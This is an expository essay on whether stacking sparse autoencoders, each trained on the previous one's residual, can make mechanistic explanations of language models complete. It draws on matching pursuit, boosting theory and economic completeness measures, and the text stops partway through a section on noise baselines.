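# Can stacked residual explanations make the interpretability of large models complete?

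## Explaining a model in stages, each fitted to what the last one missed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network computes internally. Its explanations are nearly always partial. A researcher fits a simple, readable model to the network's internal activity, and the model reproduces most of that activity but misses the rest. The researcher can then fit a second readable model to what the first missed, a third to what the second missed, and so on. Engineers have long compressed speech and images this way, and statisticians use the same method, called boosting, to build predictors. Since 2025 researchers have also done it with sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for taking apart the activity of language models. It is not obvious whether enough of these models together would amount to a complete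 explanation, or what "complete" should mean here.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, a token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. In the small open models that most of this research uses, this vector has a few thousand entries. Single entries rarely mean much, so researchers first need more meaningful units to interpret.

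The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) define the hypothesis precisely in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. An activation $a$ with $d$ entries satisfies it if $a = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions of length one and $z$ lists the strength of each. There must be far more directions than entries, any two directions must be almost perpendicular, and almost all the numbers in $z$ must be zero. The directions can outnumber the entries because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space of $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, whereas only $d$ directions can be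 exactly perpendicular.

It is unclear how much of a real model fits this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. A first explanation may miss anything in an activation that does not lie along a fixed direction.

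A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from examples. Following Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, but writing $a$ for the activation and $g$ for the SAE, its two halves are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad g(a) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

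The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, and the sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. Its column gives its direction, and its entry in $z$ gives its strength. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the model, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

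Sparsity rules come in several kinds. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent. The original design zeroes the negative numbers and relies on a penalty to keep the others few and small. Training then minimises, on average over a large sample of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - g(a)\|_2^2 + S(z),$$

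where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ is the penalty. For TopK, $S$ is zero, since the rule already enforces sparsity. For JumpReLU it is a constant times the number of non-zero entries of $z$, and in the original design a constant times their sum. The average number of latents active per token is the SAE's L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and they give 20 to 200 as the typical range of L0. So a typical SAE accounts for each token with some dozens of directions out of many thousands.

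### The recursion

What the SAE fails to reproduce, $a - g(a)$, is the residual. (The "residual stream" of a transformer is something else: the running activation vector itself.) A staged explanation starts with the whole activation as its residual and shrinks it from there. Writing $g_j$ for the $j$th stage,

$$r^{(1)} = a, \qquad r^{(j+1)} = r^{(j)} - g_j\big(r^{(j)}\big), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j\big(r^{(j)}\big).$$

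The explanation $\hat a$ after $J$ stages is the sum of the stages' outputs, and adding the last residual to it gives $a$ exactly.

For example, the activation $a = (8, 4, 1)$ has squared length $64 + 16 + 1 = 81$. If stage one returns $(8, 0, 0)$, the residual is $(0, 4, 1)$, with squared length 17, so 17/81 of the original squared length, about 21%, is still unexplained. If stage two receives this residual and returns $(0, 4, 0)$, it leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, or 1/81 of the original squared length, a little over 1%. The identity $a = \hat a + r^{(J+1)}$ holds by definition, whatever the stages return, so convergence theorems need the further assumption that stages keep removing a decent share of what they receive.

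Residual vector quantization (RVQ), boosting and boosted SAEs all follow this recursion but use different kinds of stages. In RVQ, a stage is a codebook, a finite list of vectors, and it returns the entry that best matches the residual. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which presents an audio codec, writes the procedure as a loop that adds each stage's output to the reconstruction, then subtracts it from the residual. In boosting with squared error, a stage is a simple regression. *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models* (Bühlmann, 2006) describes the method as "nothing other than repeated least squares fitting of residuals" and notes that the statistician Tukey had already proposed the two-stage version under the name "twicing". A boosting stage has to predict the residual from other variables, because the outcome is unknown when the predictor is used, whereas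 an RVQ stage takes the residual itself as input. The boosted SAEs in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) also take the residual as input. Each stage is an entire SAE with its own encoder and dictionary, trained on what the earlier SAEs left over. It can return any weighted sum of a few of its directions, which makes it much more flexible than an RVQ stage, which returns a single entry from its list.

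### New dictionaries, a wider one, or the same one again

Gadgil and colleagues prove that the output of a stack of SAEs equals a sum over a single dictionary, made by placing the stages' dictionaries side by side. Eight SAEs with $m$ latents each give $8m$ directions, and the stack's L0 is the sum of their L0s. The paper's main comparison is therefore with an "expanded" SAE, a single SAE trained in one go with the same number of latents as the stack and a similar L0.

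The stack and the expanded SAE still differ in how they are trained and in their encoders. A stack keeps the first stage's dictionary fixed while the second stage trains, whereas the expanded SAE adjusts all its directions together. The stack's second stage takes $r^{(2)}$ as input, which depends on which latents the first stage switched on. The expanded SAE's encoder, one matrix followed by one sparsity rule, cannot in general reproduce that dependence, so a stack is a wide dictionary with a deeper encoder.

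Costa and colleagues use a method that looks similar but has only one dictionary, which it reuses at every step. Their SAE adapts matching pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing. Each step finds the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the current residual, then subtracts the residual's projection onto that direction. With the three coordinate axes as the dictionary, matching pursuit decomposes $(8, 4, 1)$ exactly as in the example above. Bühlmann describes a version of boosting that chooses from a fixed list of predictors at every step, and treats it as essentially the same algorithm as matching pursuit.

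The distinction matters when weighing evidence because each method expands the explanation differently. More steps of matching pursuit raise L0 without changing the dictionary. A wider SAE enlarges the dictionary and can keep L0 the same. A new stage normally increases both. A residual that shrinks under one method is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

### What "complete" could mean

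Economists have a measure of completeness that carries over rather well. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as the share of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. The formula, which also appears in the 2019 working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

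$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any rule could achieve from the same inputs. $E_{\text{best}}$ is estimated with a lookup table that records the best prediction for every distinct combination of inputs. In the working paper, the leading theory of how people value lotteries is 95% complete, although its mean squared error, 67.38, looks bad in isolation. The best model of how people imitate random sequences is only 24% complete.

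The measure includes $E_{\text{best}}$ because human behaviour is noisy relative to what an economist can record. Two people facing the same lottery may value it differently, and no theory based only on the lottery can predict the difference. A neural network has no such noise, because its activations are a fixed function of its weights and the text. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), points out that the low-level routines in a language model's forward pass are all deterministic, though people who query a shared server can still see results vary. The random choice of the next word comes after the forward pass. So $E_{\text{best}}$ is zero, and completeness reduces to $1 - E_{\text{model}}/E_{\text{naive}}$.

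If the naive rule is to always guess the average activation, and the error is squared distance, this is explained variance, and $E_{\text{model}}/E_{\text{naive}}$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In the three-number example, FVU is 17/81 after one stage, if we take that share to be typical of activations whose average is zero. No part of an SAE's residual is noise in the economists' sense, provided the explanation has access to everything the activation depends on. An explanation based only on the current token would have a minimum error it couldn't reduce, because the activation also depends on earlier text. Gadgil and colleagues allow for an "irreducible error" in boosted SAEs, but they attribute it to SAEs being simple and regularised. That error would come from the form of the explanation, and another form might reduce it.

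Explained variance measures how completely the stages reconstruct an activation. It weights each part of the activation by its size, but the model's later layers may weight the parts differently. Suppose the next layer used only the third entry of $(8, 4, 1)$. Two stages that captured the 8 and the 4 would explain 80/81 of the squared length but nothing that affected the output.

Completeness of behaviour needs a different test: put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the model run on, and see how well it still predicts the next token. The standard score is loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

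$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H$ is the model's prediction loss: $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the activation untouched, $H^*$ with the reconstruction in its place, and $H_0$ with the activation set to zero. This is the economists' ratio again, with deletion as the naive rule and the intact model as the best one. Deletion can be a very low bar. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 12 after deletion and 2.5 with the reconstruction, then loss recovered is 95%, even though the reconstruction has made the model's loss a quarter higher.

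No ratio of this kind exists for human understanding, and the closest measure is the auto-interpretability score. A language model looks at passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of it. A language model acting as judge then predicts, from the description alone, which new passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. The score is averaged over a sample of latents, each tested separately. It leaves out the residual, so a stack that reconstructed only half of each activation could in principle score perfectly.

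Human understanding is the purpose of explaining a model, but its measure is also the least discriminating of the three. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this measure five times on the same SAE and got stable scores averaging 0.839, so a gap of about 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to trust. But when Chanin compared four SAE variants that differed in one design setting, the differences between their scores were indistinguishable from the variation between training runs and checkpoints, whereas reconstruction error did separate the variants.

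Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and warn that success on one criterion does not imply success on another. They also list a stricter requirement, that an explanation identify the computations the original model uses. A high loss recovered does not establish this, because a reconstruction could preserve the predictions while its latents divide the activation in ways the model never does.

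### Why a stage needs a limited form

Perfect scores for reconstruction and behaviour are easy to get if any function is allowed as a stage. The identity function $g(a) = a$ leaves no residual. A copy of the network matches every activation and prediction of the original but is no easier to understand. The economists' lookup table has the same defect, since it is 100% complete by construction. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly while giving no insight into the model.

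Fudenberg and Liang (2020) argue that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is little evidence of its relevance. They suggest also measuring how well the theory fits arbitrary made-up behaviour, which a good theory should fit badly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, call this poor fit restrictiveness and report it alongside completeness for each model.

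For SAEs, the restriction comes from the sparsity rule and the fixed dictionary. A stack can get around it even if every stage meets it. If we add a third stage to the toy example, returning $(0, 0, 1)$, each stage has used one latent and the residual is zero, but the full explanation is the list 8, 4, 1, which is the activation we started with. Any limit on form must therefore apply to the whole stack as well as to each stage.

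The question is whether a stack of explanations, each in a readable form, can become complete in reconstruction, behaviour and human understanding together. On the optimistic view, every stage removes some share of what is left, so enough stages will bring the residual as close to zero as anyone needs. Pessimists expect the early stages to use up the readable structure, leaving the later ones to fit leftovers that nobody can interpret. If the residual persists, others would change the kind of explanation or settle for a partial one that is good enough for its purpose.

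## The case that the stages converge

On the optimistic view, each stage only has to explain its residual slightly better than no explanation would. The earlier stages stay fixed, so small proportional gains compound. Signal processing, learning theory and statistics all have theorems of this form. Each theorem assumes that a stage can always explain at least some minimum amount of any residual, and the optimists are right about language models only if interpretable stages can do so too.

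### One step of matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced matching pursuit to decompose signals into waveforms, and its step is simple enough to analyse completely. If $u$ is the chosen direction, of length one, the step turns the residual $r$ into $r' = r - \langle r, u\rangle u$. This new residual is perpendicular to $u$, so by Pythagoras

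$$\|r'\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - \langle r,u\rangle^2 = (1-m^2)\,\|r\|^2, \qquad m = \frac{|\langle r,u\rangle|}{\|r\|}.$$

The number $m$ is the correlation between the residual and the direction, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The algorithm always picks the direction with the largest $m$.

With the coordinate axes as the dictionary and $(8, 4, 1)$ as the activation, $m^2$ is 64/81 at the first step and 16/17 at the second. Convergence doesn't require values this high. If $m^2$ is only 0.1 at every step, each step leaves 90% of the squared residual. Ten steps leave 35% of the original, and 44 steps leave less than 1%.

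### Why a spanning dictionary is enough

The residual can only get stuck if $m$ is zero, which means that it is perpendicular to every direction in the dictionary. If the dictionary spans the space, so that some weighted sum of its directions gives any vector at all, no residual except zero is perpendicular to all of them. In a space of finite dimension we can say more. The best $m$ depends only on which way the residual points, and it varies continuously with that orientation. The possible orientations form a sphere, which is closed and bounded, so the best $m$ has a smallest value $m_{\min}$ somewhere on it, and this value is above zero. After $n$ steps, therefore,

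$$\|r_n\|^2 \le (1-m_{\min}^2)^n\,\|a\|^2.$$

This is geometric decay, and *On the exponential convergence of Matching Pursuits in quasi-incoherent dictionaries* (Gribonval and Vandergheynst, 2004) cites it as a known property of the algorithm. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) states that if the dictionary does not span the space, the residual still shrinks at every step but converges to the part of the activation outside the span. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so an SAE with many thousands of latents would normally span the space.

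The guaranteed rate can be very slow. If the dictionary is the 2,304 coordinate axes, the worst residual has all its entries equal, and the best axis captures only 1/2304 of its squared length. With $m^2 = 1/2304$ at every step, the guaranteed rate takes about 1,600 steps to halve the squared residual. The algorithm is somewhat faster on this vector because each step sets one entry to zero. Half the squared length is gone after 1,152 steps and all of it after 2,304, but by then the explanation is just a list of the vector's entries.

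The convergence guarantee is much stronger for sparse activations. Gribonval and Vandergheynst use the coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different directions in it. They prove that if an activation is an exact sum of $s$ directions, with $s < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$, then matching pursuit picks only from those $s$ directions. Each step also multiplies the squared residual by at most $(1 - 1/s)(1+\mu)$, which does not explicitly depend on the dimension of the space.

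Coherence still limits $s$. If a dictionary contains 2,304 perpendicular directions and at least one more, its coherence is at least $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, so the theorem covers sums of at most 24 directions. For 24 directions, the squared residual halves about every 32 steps, compared with 1,600 in the worst case. A sum of 24 is near the bottom of the typical range of L0, and real dictionaries probably have coherence much higher than 1/48. Costa and colleagues point out that the concepts underlying natural data may overlap heavily. A single pair of directions with an inner product of 0.5 would limit the theorem to $s = 1$.

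Real activations are also unlikely to be exact sums of a few directions. For approximations that use $s$ directions, Gribonval and Vandergheynst prove that matching pursuit at some point reaches an error at most $\sqrt{1+4s}$ times the smallest possible. This result requires a stricter limit on $s$. At a coherence of 1/48, $s$ can be at most 12, which gives a factor of 7.

### The weak-learning condition

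Learning theorists asked a similar question about classifiers around 1990. They wanted to know whether many rules from a method only slightly more accurate than a coin flip could be combined into a classifier that is almost always right. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, does this by keeping a weight on every training example. In each round it fits a simple rule to the weighted examples, then shifts weight towards the examples the rule got wrong. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules.

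The weights do the job of a residual. After each update, the latest yes-or-no rule is right exactly half the time on the reweighted examples, just as a matching pursuit residual is perpendicular to the direction last used. The next rule has to find something new. If the rule in round $t$ has a weighted error of $\tfrac12 - \gamma_t$, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most

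$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2}\;\le\;\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\Big).$$

If each rule is wrong 40% of the time, then $\gamma_t = 0.1$ and the bound after 100 rounds is 13%. After a little over 450 rounds it falls below 1 in 10,000, so on a training set of 10,000 equally weighted examples the vote makes no errors.

This works indefinitely under the weak-learning condition, which assumes there is a single fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that, for every weighting of the examples, the method can find a rule with error at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. The condition has to cover every weighting because boosting keeps moving weight onto the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

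The word "fixed" matters just as much. Suppose a stack's first stage removes 1/4 of the squared residual, the next 1/9 of what is left, the next 1/16, and so on. Every stage helps, but the squared residual never falls below half its original size. If the shares are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, $J$ stages leave $1/(J+1)$ of the original, which does go to zero. Unless some stage removes everything, the residual vanishes only if the shares add up to infinity, and a fixed minimum share guarantees that they do. So even if every added stage helps in an experiment, the residual may either go to zero or level off above it.

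AdaBoost's bound also covers only the training examples. The standard guarantees for new examples weaken with more rounds, because a vote among more rules can fit more chance patterns.

### Boosting with squared error

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, work out exactly how this happens when each stage is a regression. Their data are $n$ measurements of a true function, each with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The learner is a linear smoother, such as a heavily smoothed curve. One can split the data into $n$ perpendicular patterns such that the learner captures a fraction $q_k$ of pattern $k$ whenever it is fitted. After one fit and $j$ further fits to the residuals, a share $(1-q_k)^{j+1}$ of pattern $k$ is left. If $\theta_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the true function, the expected squared error is

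$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n (1-q_k)^{2j+2}\,\theta_k^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n\big(1-(1-q_k)^{j+1}\big)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the part of the true function that boosting has not fitted, and it falls exponentially as long as every $q_k$ is above zero. The right-hand sum is the noise that boosting has fitted. It rises towards $\sigma^2$ in smaller and smaller increments, which partly explains why boosting is slow to overfit. In the limit, boosting reproduces the data exactly, noise included, and the error equals $\sigma^2$. Some finite number of rounds always gives a lower error, unless the learner already reproduces the data in a single fit. Bühlmann and Yu recommend choosing the number of rounds with a test set or cross-validation.

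Sparsity also helps the stages converge. Bühlmann proved that boosting with squared error recovers the true function as the sample grows, even when the number of candidate predictors grows almost exponentially with the sample size. The proof assumes that the sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients stays bounded.

Activations contain no noise, so the closest equivalent to overfitting is a dictionary that fits chance patterns in the training text. Gadgil and colleagues trained their SAEs on 800 million tokens and evaluated them on 7 million others, so such overfitting would show up in their test scores. It seems less worrying than the possibility that later stages fit real structure that people can't interpret.

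Bühlmann and Yu also describe a case in which boosting has no effect. If every $q_k$ is either 0 or 1, as in ordinary least squares, the first fit captures everything the learner can detect, and all later fits return zero. A further stage helps only if it can detect something that earlier stages captured only partly or could not detect at all. Boosted SAEs may meet this condition because each stage learns a new dictionary.

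### How many directions the explanation needs

Geometric bounds that depend on the dimension are weak for short explanations. With $m^2 = 1/2304$, a hundred steps are only guaranteed to remove about 4% of the squared residual. Approximation theorists also have bounds that depend on the size of the weights needed to write the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, regardless of the dimension. The variation norm $V$ measures this size as the smallest total of the weights' absolute values that any such sum can achieve or approach. If $V \le 1$, the activation lies in the convex hull of the dictionary directions and their opposites.

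For every $n$, some sum of $n$ directions has a squared error of at most $V^2/n$, and no better rate holds for dictionaries in general. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) explains which step-by-step methods achieve this rate. One is the orthogonal greedy algorithm, which achieves it up to a constant factor. It chooses directions by the same rule as matching pursuit, but after each choice it recomputes the strengths of all the directions chosen so far. The paper also proves faster rates for dictionaries whose convex hull is small in a precise sense.

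Plain matching pursuit converges much more slowly than the orthogonal method in the worst case. After decades of work on the exact rate, *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (Klusowski and Siegel, 2023) essentially settled it by constructing a dictionary on which the rate matches the best known upper bound. In the worst case, the length of the residual shrinks like $n^{-0.182}$, so its square shrinks like $n^{-0.36}$. To cut the squared error bound by a factor of ten, the orthogonal method needs ten times as many directions, while plain matching pursuit needs about 550 times as many.

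With two directions 10 degrees apart in a plane, for example, plain matching pursuit alternates between them after its first step. Each later step removes only 3% of the squared residual, so halving it takes about 23 steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes both strengths together and finishes in two steps.

One attraction of stacking is that it never damages earlier stages, because it never revises them. But this also means it cannot correct early strengths that later directions have made wrong. The orthogonal method is a reasonable compromise for interpretability, since it keeps the chosen directions, and presumably most of their descriptions, and changes only how strongly each one is active. Boosted SAEs leave the earlier strengths unchanged and add each new output in full. Klusowski and Siegel show that adding only a fraction of each new term is enough to improve the worst-case rate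 of matching pursuit.

Worst-case dictionaries are artificial, and real ones may behave much better. A more basic limitation is that $V$ may be large. If an activation of length one is an equal mixture of $s$ perpendicular directions, and the dictionary contains only those directions, then each weight is $1/\sqrt{s}$, so $V^2 = s$ and the bound is $s/n$, which is useless until $n$ exceeds $s$. Fast convergence requires the activation to be a combination of few dictionary directions, so it again depends on the linear representation hypothesis.

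Siegel and Xu also quote a bound for targets that the dictionary expresses well only in part. For any vector $h$ with variation norm $V_h$, the orthogonal method satisfies

$$\|r_n\|^2 \le \|a-h\|^2 + \frac{C\,V_h^2}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If $h$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary can express cheaply, the bound falls quickly until it reaches the size of the expensive part, $a - h$. Progress beyond that point is still possible but may be very slow. So even the favourable theory allows for a stack that improves rapidly over a few stages and then almost stops.

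### What this requires of interpretable stages

For a stack of interpretable models, the weak-learning condition would be that some fixed $\delta > 0$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|r^{(j)}-g_j(r^{(j)})\big\|^2 \le (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|r^{(j)}\big\|^2 \quad\text{for every stage } j,$$

where the average is over text that nobody used in training and every $g_j$ is a model that people can interpret. If the activations average zero, FVU after $J$ stages is then at most $(1-\delta)^J$. Behaviour would follow eventually, because the rest of the network is a continuous function of the activation, although a small residual could still have a large effect along the way. Human understanding does not follow from the inequality at all. It enters only through the requirement that each $g_j$ be interpretable, which makes that requirement the hard part.

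Unlike matching pursuit, which subtracts an exact projection, an SAE stage can make a residual longer, because its encoder only estimates the strengths. Subtracting the stage's output $g$ from the residual $r$ changes the squared length of the residual by $\|g\|^2 - 2\langle r, g\rangle$, which is positive if the stage overshoots. This is not a serious problem on average. If a stage's output correlates with the residual, subtracting a suitable multiple of that output removes a share $m^2$ of the average squared residual, where $m$ is now the correlation over the whole data set. The rescaling does not affect which inputs activate each latent. The condition therefore requires that, whatever the earlier stages leave, some interpretable model has an output that correlates with it on new text to at least some fixed degree.

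The training method can break this condition even when the residual still has readable structure. Gadgil and colleagues keep the sparsity penalty at the same strength for every stage. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths, and every direction has length one. Using direction $u$ with strength $c$ then lowers the loss by $2c\langle r,u\rangle - c^2 - \lambda c$, which is positive for some $c$ only if $\langle r,u\rangle > \lambda/2$. As the residuals get shorter, fewer latents satisfy this inequality. Once every residual is shorter than $\lambda/2$, a new stage minimizes its loss by returning zero, apart from a constant offset. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so they avoid this problem.

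Gadgil and colleagues give a formal argument for boosting SAEs, but it does not show that the error converges to zero. Training starts from random weights, so repeated runs on the same data produce different stacks. Gadgil and colleagues split the expected squared error on a new activation into a variance term, which measures how much the reconstructions differ between runs, and a bias term, the squared distance from the activation to the average reconstruction. Their Proposition A.8 bounds the bias term as the number of stages goes to infinity. Assumption A.4 is that the bias on the new activation exceeds the average bias on the training activations by at most a constant $\varepsilon_G$. Assumption A.6 is that, with enough stages, the average training bias is at most another constant, $\varepsilon_I$. These assumptions immediately imply that the bias on the new activation is at most $\varepsilon_I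 + \varepsilon_G$.

Neither constant has to be small. A stack that stalled with half of the squared length unexplained would satisfy Assumption A.6, with $\varepsilon_I$ equal to that half. The proposition also puts no limit on the variance term. Gadgil and colleagues call the result "not surprising" given the assumptions and offer it mainly as motivation. They note that the assumptions may fail on text unlike the training data, or if the SAEs are too constrained, and that results about recovering human-interpretable features would be more useful. Replacing Assumption A.6 with the weak-learning condition would give a bound that shrinks to zero, but the pessimists deny that this condition holds.

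Whether the stages converge is therefore an empirical question. The best measure is the share of the remaining variance that each stage removes on new text. The total explained by the whole stack is less useful because it can be high even when those shares are shrinking rapidly. In the experiments, training error fell with each of the eight stages. This is encouraging but doesn't establish convergence, since error can fall at every stage without approaching zero, as in the example with shares of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

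The share of the remaining error that each stage removes also has to be fairly large. Suppose the first SAE leaves an FVU of 10% and we want 0.1%. Seven more stages are enough if each removes half of the error it receives, but 44 are needed if each removes a tenth. At 50 active latents per stage, the resulting 45-stage stack would use 2,250 latents per token, nearly as many as the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma 2 2B activation.

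Finally, optimists need to show that later stages find more than a large dictionary would find in any vector. The convergence theorems apply to every vector, including random ones. By a rough calculation, if a vector has 2,304 independent random entries and a dictionary has 16,000 random directions, the single best direction captures a little under 1% of the vector's squared length, and the 50 best together capture about a fifth. A stage that used 50 latents to remove a tenth of its residual's squared length would do worse. Later stages should therefore have to outperform the same SAE trained on noise, and the descriptions of their latents should have to predict when those latents are active on new text. This may get harder with every stage, since *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes matching pursuit residuals as tending towards a generic noise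 relative to the dictionary.

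## The case that the leftovers become uninterpretable

Pessimists can accept all of the convergence theorems and still argue that the residual becomes uninterpretable as it shrinks. An early stage removes the parts of an activation that a few of its directions reproduce well, and passes on the rest. Every later stage therefore works on what earlier interpretable models failed to fit. The error could fall towards zero while we learned nothing about the model from the later stages.

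### How a sparse stage selects its leftovers

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simple case of this selection. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as $a\,v_1 + b\,g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", $a$ is the cue's strength, and $g$ represents the many ways of wording and ordering the same reasoning. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains exactly these directions, so any failure comes from the sparsity penalty. This penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values.

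The best strengths are easy to work out. As before, a strength below the cutoff of $\lambda/2$ becomes zero, and the penalty weakens the others by the same amount. The cue has a single large strength, so it loses little. The strengths in $bg$ are each around $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and if $k$ is large nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length recovered from this part is at most

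$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the bound is 48% if $g$ spreads over 100 directions and 0.3% if it spreads over 900. In the second case, the cue keeps nine tenths of its strength, the stage explains about half of the squared length, and the residual contains almost everything except the cue. Running the same stage again removes nothing, because no strength left in the residual exceeds $\lambda/2$.

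Ma and colleagues prove an analogous theorem for TopK. Their model, which they describe as intentionally simplified, covers only the choice of strengths, not how an SAE learns its dictionary. Still, the theorem shows that a sparse stage can leave a large part of an activation behind even when it has all the right directions.

### When the residual looks like noise

*Adaptive greedy approximations* (Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda, 1997) gives a more general result of this kind for matching pursuit. It concerns $C(r)$, the residual's best correlation with any direction in the dictionary, which is the quantity $m$ in the analysis of a single step. The residual is rescaled to length one after every step, so that only its orientation matters. According to Mallat's *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing* (1999), for particular dictionaries these rescaled residuals converge to an attractor, a set of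 vectors that correlate poorly with every dictionary direction. On the attractor, $C$ stays close to a constant $C_{\mathcal D}$, which depends on the dictionary and not on the original signal. The process is also chaotic, although this has been proved only for a particular dictionary in a low-dimensional space, and the evidence in higher dimensions is numerical.

Mallat's example uses a 5,782-sample recording of the word "greasy" and a dictionary of short tones of every pitch, length and position. After 250 steps, the residual has about 3% of the recording's squared length, and the sound rebuilt from those 250 tones is of excellent quality. The correlation between the residual and its best-matching tone keeps falling until about step 1,400, then levels off at 0.06. From then on, each step removes only 0.36% of the residual's squared length, so halving it takes about 190 steps. With white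 noise added to the recording, the correlation reaches the same level after 76 steps.

This gives a stopping test. The method adds directions only while $C(r) > C_{\mathcal D}$, meaning the residual correlates with the dictionary better than noise does. On the noisy recording, the 76 directions that pass the test give intelligible speech with most of the noise gone. For a dictionary of $N$ perpendicular directions, Mallat takes the threshold from Gaussian white noise, whose best correlation is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N/N}$ for large $N$. With $N = 5{,}782$ that is 0.055, close to the 0.06 for the dictionary of tones. *Blind Denoising with Random Greedy Pursuits* (2013) instead gives a formula for the probability that pure noise would correlate at least as well as the residual does, given the size of the dictionary. Mallat warns that such methods have an intuitive justification but no firm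 mathematical foundation.

### How much of pure noise a dictionary explains

A stack of SAEs needs the same comparison, because a large dictionary explains part of any vector, even a random one. How much it explains depends on the number of entries, $d$, and the number of random directions, $n$. For $d = 2{,}304$ and $n = 16{,}384$, a typical direction has a correlation of about $1/48$, or 0.02, with a random vector. The best one has a correlation of about

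$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.4}{2304}} \approx 0.09,$$

so subtracting its projection removes about 0.8% of the squared length. If we drew a fresh set of 16,384 directions before every step, 100 steps would remove over half. With one fixed set the later picks are weaker, and 100 of them remove roughly a third.

A stack falls between these cases, since its dictionary changes from stage to stage but not within a stage. Suppose each of eight stages had a new random dictionary and used its best 50 directions to remove a fifth of the remaining squared length. The stack would then remove about 83% of a random vector's squared length. Each stage would satisfy the weak-learning condition with $\delta = 0.2$, even though a random vector has no structure to learn.

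Testing on held-out text doesn't remove this problem, because random directions aren't fitted to any data and so do just as well on new vectors. Each stage therefore needs a noise baseline as well as held-out data, and the noise should have the same covariance as the residual. If a residual varied in only 500 dimensions, for example, the best of 16,384 random directions in those dimensions would remove 3.9% of its squared length instead of 0.8%.

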